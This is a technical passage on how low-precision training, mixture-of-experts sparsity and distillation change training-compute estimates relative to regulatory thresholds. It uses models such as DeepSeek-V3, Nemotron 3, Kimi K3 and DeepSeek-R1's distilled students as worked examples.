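Nvidia's result would have surprised many researchers a year earlier. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had trained 465 small models at various precisions and proposed that rounding makes a model behave like a smaller one. Their formula for the effective number of parameters is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

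where each P is a number of bits: for the parameters (w), for the signals between layers (a), and for the stored values that attention looks back at (kv). The γs are fitted constants that express how sensitive each part is to rounding, and the numerical fit also includes a small offset in each exponent. Every factor approaches 1 as the number of bits rises, so extra bits bring less and less.

With the fitted constants, 8 bits throughout gives 0.93 × 0.89 × 1.00, or 0.83N. At 4 bits the factors are 0.70, 0.33 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.19N. A model with 12 billion parameters would have an effective size of 9.9 billion at 8 bits and 2.3 billion at 4. Assuming that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bits, Kumar and colleagues found that 7 to 8 bits gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They warned that going below 4 bits would force developers to make models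 more than four times larger.

The specific numbers did not hold up. Kumar and colleagues fitted them to models with at most 220 million parameters, using integer rounding in the forward pass, and cautioned that other setups would give different constants. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found significant deviations from the formula's predictions. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method and lowered the best precision to about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the general idea, modeling lower precision as a reduction in effective parameters.

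Castro and colleagues refined it by separating the two passes. In their formula, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of text:

L = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Here A, B, E, α, β and γ are constants fitted to FP8 runs, the baseline, where both efficiencies equal 1. Their FP4 method, which does all the large matrix multiplications of the linear layers in MXFP4, had a measured parameter efficiency of 0.64 and data efficiency of 0.94, compared with 0.50 and 0.15 for the best earlier 4-bit method they tested. These values come from 30-million-parameter models, although a 7-billion-parameter run also stayed stable.

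Matching an FP8 model with this method takes 1/0.64 times the parameters and 1/0.94 times the text, and therefore 1.66 times the operations. Because FP4 runs 1.8 times as fast, the larger run still finishes slightly sooner, which is why Castro and colleagues consider FP4 competitive. But a run that needed 7 × 10^24 operations in FP8 would need 1.16 × 10^25 in FP4, so it would exceed the European threshold only in FP4.

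Using low-precision floating-point arithmetic does not help a developer stay under a compute threshold. Rounding discards information, so an operation in FP4 contributes at most as much to a model as the same operation in BF16, and a developer needs at least as many of them for the same result. If anything, the operation count overstates the capability of a low-precision model. Lower precision does make each operation cheaper. A developer with $12 million for B200 chips could afford about 10^25 operations in BF16, or 2.7 times as many in mostly FP4 arithmetic. More developers can then reach the threshold, which weakens the argument that the cost of compute keeps small firms out of scope.

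### Large models trained in FP8 and FP4

FP8 training had already worked at scale for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. By mid-2026 Nvidia had used FP4 to train two mixture-of-experts models at a much larger scale than its 12-billion-parameter test. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe these models.

| Model | Main precision of the arithmetic | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
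| Nvidia's 2025 test model | FP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | FP4 | 12.7 billion | 25 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | FP4 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FP8 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Nvidia says the Ultra run is, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable NVFP4 training. To check the effect of rounding, Nvidia copied the unfinished model at three points, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This is a weaker test than a complete second run in BF16, because the copies started from weights trained in FP4. At one stage the Ultra run began to diverge, and switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so low precision was probably not the cause.

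By the end of the Super run, the gradients of 7% of the parameters were exactly zero. In a shorter comparison on a smaller model, FP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, because it rounds to zero some gradients that BF16 can represent. Even a "4-bit" run uses a mixture of precisions. Nvidia kept the last 15% of both networks in higher precision, along with the attention layers and several other parts. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to attention but leaves the most sensitive products there in BF16.

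DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores most of its experts in a 4-bit format (FP4) to save memory but computes in an 8-bit format (FP8), according to the specification sheet *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) explains that the software converts the stored values back to FP8 before multiplying them. The model has 1.6 trillion total parameters. DeepSeek says it pretrained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens; the table uses the specification sheet's figure of 33 trillion. The estimated pretraining compute is 3% below the European threshold. The Commission also counts post-training compute, so the full total may well be above the threshold.

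The training precision of many other models is unknown. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) mentions rumours that OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-120B in FP4, but reports finding no public documentation. A regulator can estimate training compute from the parameters and tokens without knowing the precision, but needs the precision to check that total against chip-hours.

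### Integers and ternary weights

The European rule is harder to apply to integer arithmetic because its definition covers only floating-point operations. Castro and colleagues describe JetFire, a method that trains language models with 8-bit integers, reaches accuracy comparable to 16-bit training and runs about 40% faster overall. It divides matrices into 32 × 32 blocks, each with its own scale factor.

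For each result within a block, the chip performs 32 integer multiplications and 32 integer additions. It then uses roughly one floating-point multiplication to rescale the sum and one floating-point addition to add it to the running total. About 3% of these operations are therefore floating-point. Read literally, the European rule would count about 9 × 10^23 operations from a run of 3 × 10^25, plus those from attention and other floating-point steps. The Californian rule would count all 3 × 10^25.

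Training with integer arithmetic looks feasible at 8 bits, though nobody has published such a run near 10^25 operations. Integers work much less well at 4 bits. The best 4-bit integer method that Castro and colleagues tested needs about 13 times as many operations as FP8 training to reach the same loss, as estimated from its parameter and data efficiencies. Another method repeatedly broke down in longer runs. A developer that wanted to avoid the European count by training with integers would therefore have to give up most of the savings from 4-bit chips.

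Ternary models restrict each parameter to −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying a number by one of these leaves it unchanged, makes it zero or flips its sign, so in principle no multiplication is needed. On present chips, this saves no computation in training. Kumar and colleagues point out that both inputs to a matrix multiplication must have the same precision, so the chip expands the ternary parameters to match the other input and performs the usual 6ND operations.

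A chip designed for ternary arithmetic could skip some of the multiplications. The forward pass would need one addition per parameter and token instead of a multiplication and an addition. The part of the backward pass that carries the error to the previous layer also uses the ternary parameters, so it too would need only one addition. Computing the parameters' gradients would still take two operations, because it multiplies signals by errors, and neither is ternary. The total would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 operations per parameter and token, or 4ND.

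For the invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, 4ND is 8 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^25, which would put it below the European threshold. However, the model would be worse. *QuEST* kept training stable with single-bit parameters and signals, but about 4 bits gave better models for the same computing resources. A ternary model would need more parameters or more text to make up the lost quality, and a 50% increase in either would bring the count back to 1.2 × 10^25.

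## DeepSeek-V3: a sparse model below the European threshold

Low precision makes each operation faster, while a mixture of experts reduces the number of operations. DeepSeek-V3 is a well-documented example. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model scored 88.5 on MMLU and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time.

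### How the router picks experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them replace the usual single feed-forward network with 257 small networks called experts. One shared expert processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and each token goes to eight of them.

A small component called the router makes the selection. When a token reaches the layer, it has the form of a list u of 7,168 numbers. The router holds a list of the same length, e_i, for each routed expert and computes a score:

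s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

The product u · e_i is large when the two lists point in a similar direction, and the sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. The router divides each of their scores by the sum of all eight to get that expert's weight. The layer then multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the shared expert's output. With only two experts and scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

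Without a correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts, which wastes the others. DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting the top eight. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. This kept the load even enough that DeepSeek never had to drop tokens, as some systems do when an expert is full.

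An expert that the router does not select for a token performs no multiplications for it in the forward pass, and none in the backward pass either, because it had no effect on the prediction. N in 6ND therefore has to be the number of active parameters. Counting expert by expert gives the same total. The routed experts hold about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters, and with an even load each expert processes 8 of every 256 tokens, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. Multiplying the total parameters by all the tokens would count each routed expert as processing 32 times as many tokens as it did.

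### One training run, three very different totals

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the arithmetic.

| What an outsider knows | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^24 | One third |
| Total parameters and tokens | 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^25 | Six times |
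| Chip-hours, at the BF16 peak | 2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^24 | Just below |
| Chip-hours, at the FP8 peak | 2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1.98 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^25 | Twice |

The Commission's counting method uses the total based on active parameters. The Californian and New York laws also count operations used in training, so the same total applies.

DeepSeek-V3 is well below the threshold even after allowing for what 6ND omits, such as part of attention and an extra module that predicts tokens further ahead during training. The omitted operations would have to be twice the number counted to bring the total to 10^25. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, and DeepSeek used answers from one of its R1 models in post-training. But a model of V3's size needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token, so it would have to generate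 90 trillion tokens to make up the difference, six times as many as V3 was pretrained on.

An estimate based only on total parameters and tokens is 18 times too high and puts the model far over the European threshold. Chip-hours alone do little to establish whether the model is over the threshold. At peak speed they give an upper bound, which is above the threshold in FP8. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed in its example, they give 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16 and 9.9 × 10^24 in FP8, which is just below the threshold. The usual utilisation range of 20 to 60% gives between 4.0 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 in FP8.

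The true total is below even that range. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so 3.3 × 10^24 operations amount to 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak. Part of the shortfall comes from sending tokens to the chips that hold their experts. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight machines and found that communication took about as long as computation. It overlapped the two, sent each token to at most four machines, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. Attention and some other steps also ran at higher precision than FP8.

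Low utilisation also raised the cost of training. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. At the same cost per operation, 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, whereas Clark estimated $6.9 million at 40% utilisation.

### What the idle parameters are worth

The total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is a fair count, but it doesn't reflect whatever the model gains from the 634 billion parameters it doesn't use for any given token. Several groups have measured that gain by training many small models under controlled conditions.

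Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, fixed the training compute and varied the total number of parameters and the sparsity, defined as the share of inactive experts. At every budget they tried, loss fell as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could train on more text with the same number of operations. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, found the same shift in over 280 models with up to 5 billion parameters. Under their fitted law, the best dense model for a budget of 10^22 operations has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best 32-expert model has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

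The size of the saving is harder to pin down. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, express it as "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs. Working at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, they trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiments they changed one feature of the design at a time, held the operations per token constant, and used between about 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations per run. Leaving out a term that is practically zero, their fitted formula is

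EL = (A + 0.0163)^x, with x = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

A is the share of experts that are active, counting shared ones. G is the granularity, twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. C is the training compute. The logarithm bases shown are the ones that reproduce the published examples. With 3.1% of experts active, a granularity of 12 and 10^22 operations, the exponent is −0.65 and the leverage is 7.2.

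To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture of experts reached a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores with about a seventh of the operations. Because both models trained on the same amount of text, the test doesn't show how much compute a larger dense model would have needed to reach that loss with less text.

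DeepSeek-V3 has 3.5% of its experts active and a granularity of 7. For such a design, the formula gives a leverage of 6.7 at 10^22 operations. If the same ratio held for the full run, a dense model would have needed about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to match V3's loss, more than twice the European threshold. The formula also predicts that leverage grows with scale, which would make the figure higher. But both estimates are extrapolations, since V3's run was about 10,000 times larger than the largest in the main experiments.

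*Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reports a somewhat smaller effect. Moonshot trained small models with eight active routed experts and one shared expert, and varied the total number of experts. To reach a loss of 1.5, models with 256 experts, the number in DeepSeek-V3, needed 1.15 times as many operations as models with 384. Models with 128 experts needed 1.39 times as many, and models with 64 needed 1.69 times as many. The formula of Tian and colleagues predicts a factor of about two between 64 and 384 experts, if the experts have the same relative size as in the Kimi K2 model, so it may overstate V3's advantage. Still, a leverage of just over three would be enough to put V3's dense equivalent at 10^25 operations.

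Models with a lower loss usually do better on practical tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that scores on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge closely followed the loss, whatever the sparsity. On reading comprehension, however, sparse models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suspect this is because sparse models perform fewer operations per token when answering. In a further experiment, writing out intermediate reasoning helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, which fits that explanation.

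Inactive parameters seem to help most with stored knowledge. On the benchmark in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), Alibaba's mixture-of-experts Qwen models beat dense Qwen models with the same number of active parameters. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese financial certification exams, compared nine open-weight models and found a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameters. But a comparison of nine models from different developers can't isolate the effect of size, and one of the DeepSeek models outscored several models with about twice as many parameters.

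### Where the saving levels off and what it costs in memory

The constant 0.0163 in Tian and colleagues' formula limits how much a developer can gain by adding experts. Halving DeepSeek-V3's active share to 1.75% would raise its leverage from 6.7 to 8.8, and a second halving would raise it to 10.6. At 10^22 operations, the leverage would stay below 14 however small the share became.

Other experiments have not found a clear limit to useful sparsity. In Moonshot's tests, going from 64 to 128 experts and from 128 to 256 each saved just over a sixth of the operations. Moonshot stopped at 384 because greater sparsity made the infrastructure more complex. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a Tencent study with 446 training experiments, found that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models grow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that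 higher sparsity lowered the achievable loss at each of five compute budgets, when the budget counted only the model's operations.

Memory is the more immediate limit, because the chips must store every expert, including the idle ones. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on a single chip. When Abnar and colleagues capped the total number of parameters, loss fell with sparsity only up to a point and then rose, because a small model with very few active parameters does too little computation per token. The best sparsity was higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets.

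Ludziejewski and colleagues worked out how many experts would give the lowest loss on common hardware, with each token using one expert and each parameter taking two bytes:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (consumer card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

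A "1" means that a dense model is best. When memory is fixed, making every parameter active becomes the better choice as training compute grows. But sparsity can also help when memory is tight. In a direct test, models with two or four experts and 1.1 billion parameters in total reached a lower loss than a dense model of the same total size and training compute, because they used fewer operations per token and so could train on more text.

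The memory requirement matters for the threshold because it limits who can save operations this way. Even if the operation count is low, a developer needs a cluster with enough memory and fast enough links to hold and train the whole model.

### Zeros in data sheets and sparse attention

On data sheets for recent Nvidia chips, "sparsity" refers to a hardware feature unrelated to a model's experts. The chips can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. This doubles the peak speed, and data sheets often print the doubled figure, which for the H100 is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16 instead of 10^15. Large training runs rarely use the feature because the parameters do not normally contain zeros in that pattern.

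An outsider who used the doubled speed from the data sheet would double every estimate based on chip-hours. At peak speed, DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours would then appear to allow 2 × 10^25 operations in BF16 and 4 × 10^25 in FP8. The error cancels out only if the developer measured utilisation against the same doubled peak. For a model actually trained with half its parameters at zero, 6ND would count up to twice as many operations as the chips performed. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) studied such models and found that the share of parameters set to zero changes the part of the loss that depends on model size, by a factor that quickly levels off, but has little effect on the part that depends on the amount of text.

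Sparse attention reduces a different part of the computation. In ordinary attention the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. *DeepSeek V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the earlier tokens and, in some layers, compares each token with only the 1,024 most relevant compressed entries. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, according to the model's page on an inference dashboard by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so the reduction must come from the attention step, even though V3.2 already had a form of sparse attention.

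The 6ND estimate omits some attention operations, and adding them with the formula of Kaplan and colleagues would overcount a model with sparse attention. For V4-Pro, the overcount could determine whether the total reaches the European threshold, because its pretraining estimate is only 3% below it. If all 61 layers had ordinary attention as wide as the model itself, an average passage length of about 3,400 tokens would bring the estimate up to the threshold. Calculating the addition for V4-Pro's actual design requires knowing how long the passages were and how each layer selects entries.

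### Open-weight models in 2026

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the threshold. That was typical of large open-weight models for a while, but the largest ones have since reached the threshold.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND, active | 6ND, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
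| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

A.X K2, from the Korean company SKT, is about the same size as DeepSeek-V3 but took half the training compute because SKT used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro, by contrast, took three times as much training compute as V3. DeepSeek kept V3's width and number of layers and put the new parameters into more and larger experts. Total parameters grew 2.4-fold but active parameters grew by only a third, so most of the increase in compute came from training on more than twice as much text. If compute were counted using total parameters, V4-Pro would exceed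 the Californian threshold as well as the European one.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, puts the active parameters at 104.2 billion, more than three times as many as in Kimi K2. At that size, pretraining passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens. Pretraining K3 on the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for K2 would take 9.7 × 10^24 operations, and post-training adds more, so K3 has probably crossed the threshold. Moonshot has since trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size and scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench*. Under the Commission's rule for later training by the same provider, the operations used in that training count toward K3's total.

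Moonshot AI says in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes in architecture, data and training methods together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. The company also acknowledges that K3 was still behind the best closed models overall. The research group Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models of 2026 trailed closed ones by four months on average. Developers of sparse models near the frontier have thus used the saved operations to train larger models on more text, which brings their training compute back up to 10^25 operations. The American threshold of 10^26 is much further away. A developer training a model with 104.2 billion active parameters would need 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

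## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: capability copied from a larger model

A sparse model saves operations within its own training run, while distillation saves them by drawing on operations that went into another model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also released six much smaller models that had learned to reason from examples R1 produced during its development. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made them.

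### Six students and one dataset

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Partway through, DeepSeek used an unfinished version of R1 to generate several answers to each of a large set of problems, and kept only those that were correct and readable. This produced about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more, covering tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, came partly from V3's fine-tuning data.

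DeepSeek collected these examples to train R1 and then reused them to train the smaller models, known as students. Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek trained each student on the full set of examples two or three times, using next-token prediction as in pretraining. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them considerably.

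The scores below are percentages. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last column estimates training compute as 6ND, counting three passes through the data.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench | Fine-tuning (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 5.4 × 10^20 |
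| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | |

The smallest student gained mainly in mathematics, where it beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points. It scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o in both science and programming. The larger students came much closer to R1 on all three tests.

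The dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Three passes over the dataset come to 12.9 billion tokens, so fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 12.9 × 10^9, or about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for the 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning therefore added 0.07% to the base model's pretraining compute and used a four-thousandth of the European threshold.

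DeepSeek also tested whether the small model could learn to reason without a teacher, by putting the same 32-billion-parameter base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, well below the student on every test. Its training probably also used more compute than the student's. Each step trained on 512 answers, so the run involved at least 5.1 million answers. If the average answer had 5,000 tokens, writing the answers (2N operations per token) and learning from them (6N) would have taken 6.6 × 10^21 operations, more than twice the student's total.

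### What a thousand examples can add

So little training cannot have taught the students much mathematics from scratch. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little training is enough. They began with 59,000 questions and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then selected 1,000 that covered 50 fields and favoured long reasoning. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is Alibaba's general-purpose fine-tune of the base model in DeepSeek's experiment. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At peak BF16 speed, that is at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, a hundredth of what DeepSeek's student needed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $14.

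| Model (all 32 billion parameters) | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none reported | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with control of its thinking time | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1's Qwen student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the fine-tuning raised the score from 8 correct answers to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples brought little extra benefit, while choosing 1,000 at random, or only for length or variety, lowered scores by about 30 points on average. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the examples' answers correct. The model seems to have learned working habits, such as taking many steps and checking them, and applied them to mathematics it had picked up in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes that reasoning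 ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

Still, the teacher and the amount of data both matter. R1's student, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, did much better on AIME, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes their improved version, s1.1, which uses reasoning written by R1 instead of Gemini. The base model also sets limits. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

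Most of the operations behind a distilled reasoning model are in the base model's pretraining, which a compute threshold counts. The fine-tuning that makes the base model much stronger adds too little compute to noticeably change the total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they calculate that lowering the loss by 2% takes 14.4% more compute. Fine-tuning took 0.07% of the original training compute for R1's student and less than 0.001% for s1. The rule would count neither fine-tuning run despite the gains, because loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of how well a model works through a competition problem.

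### When distillation saves compute

A developer can also distil during pretraining. In that form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token in the text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this at Apple with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the student's loss to the formula

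L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L\*))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameters and D_S the tokens it learns from. L\* is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The first term is the loss the student would have if it imitated the teacher perfectly. The rest is the loss added by imperfect imitation, which shrinks with more parameters and more text. The fit predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those it was fitted to.

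The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss, and takes less compute to run. Lowering L_T reduces the first term but can increase the imitation term, because a much stronger teacher is harder for the student to copy. Beyond some point, a better teacher therefore raises the student's loss, an effect known as the capacity gap. The constant d₁ marks the ratio between the teacher's loss and L\* at which the balance between the two terms shifts.

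To compare distillation with ordinary training at equal compute, Busbridge and colleagues split the cost into three parts. With the usual approximation of 2N operations for a forward pass, these are

C = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

for training the student, running the teacher over the student's text and training the teacher on its own D_T tokens. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. With enough compute or text, ordinary training always catches up. If the developer has to train the teacher for a single student, ordinary training wins at every budget. Distillation can pay off when the teacher has another use, such as serving customers or teaching several students.

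R1 met that last condition, since DeepSeek released it as a product and used one dataset to train six students. The formula doesn't apply directly to the students, because they learned from text after pretraining and DeepSeek measured test scores instead of loss, but the reasoning about compute still applies. Distillation reduces the total operations needed to produce a capability only if several models share the teacher. It mostly moves operations from the student to the teacher, so its effect on a threshold depends on whether the law counts the teacher's operations.

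### Whose operations count?

The table applies different counts to R1's two largest students and to a hypothetical one with 20 billion parameters. The hypothetical student learns from the probabilities of the 200-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, and both of these models train on 10 trillion tokens. For the Llama student, the table uses the roughly 15 trillion tokens on which Meta pretrained the base model.

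| Operations included | R1's Qwen student, 32 billion | R1's Llama student, 70 billion | Invented student, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation run only | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Also the base model's pretraining | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | no separate base |
| Also the teacher's outputs | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's training | 6.8 to 7.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

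Creating the dataset, including the answers that were rejected, took DeepSeek 5,000 H800 chip-hours. At the chip's peak FP8 speed, that is at most 3.6 × 10^22 operations, too few to change the totals for R1's students. The teacher's training consists of V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations plus R1's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. DeepSeek reports 142,000 chip-hours for this later training, or at most 1.0 × 10^24 operations. The last row gives ranges because this figure is an upper bound.

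When a developer builds on existing weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to pretrain them. DeepSeek did not release its dataset with the models, so the teacher's outputs count as private synthetic data, but the exemption for parent models excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The total for R1's 32-billion-parameter student is therefore 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. Under the Commission's one-third rule for modifications, the fine-tuning is also far too small to make DeepSeek the provider of a new model.

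The exemption makes no difference to this student, which would stay below 10^25 even with R1's full training included. If the teacher's training were included, the Llama student might cross the threshold and the invented student certainly would, because its teacher alone used 1.2 × 10^25. Under the exemption, the invented student counts for only 5.2 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could train such a teacher, never put it on the market and sell only the student. Whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators check for unreleased models.

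Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to close this loophole by counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including the training of a teacher. They understood the Commission's draft guidelines to count the teacher's training, but the final version exempts it. They would exclude openly available resources that the developer got for free, because records of their origins are often poor and anyone can use them. A developer's own open releases might still count if they were less than six months old when work on the new model began, because otherwise the developer could publish a half-finished model and restart its compute count from zero.

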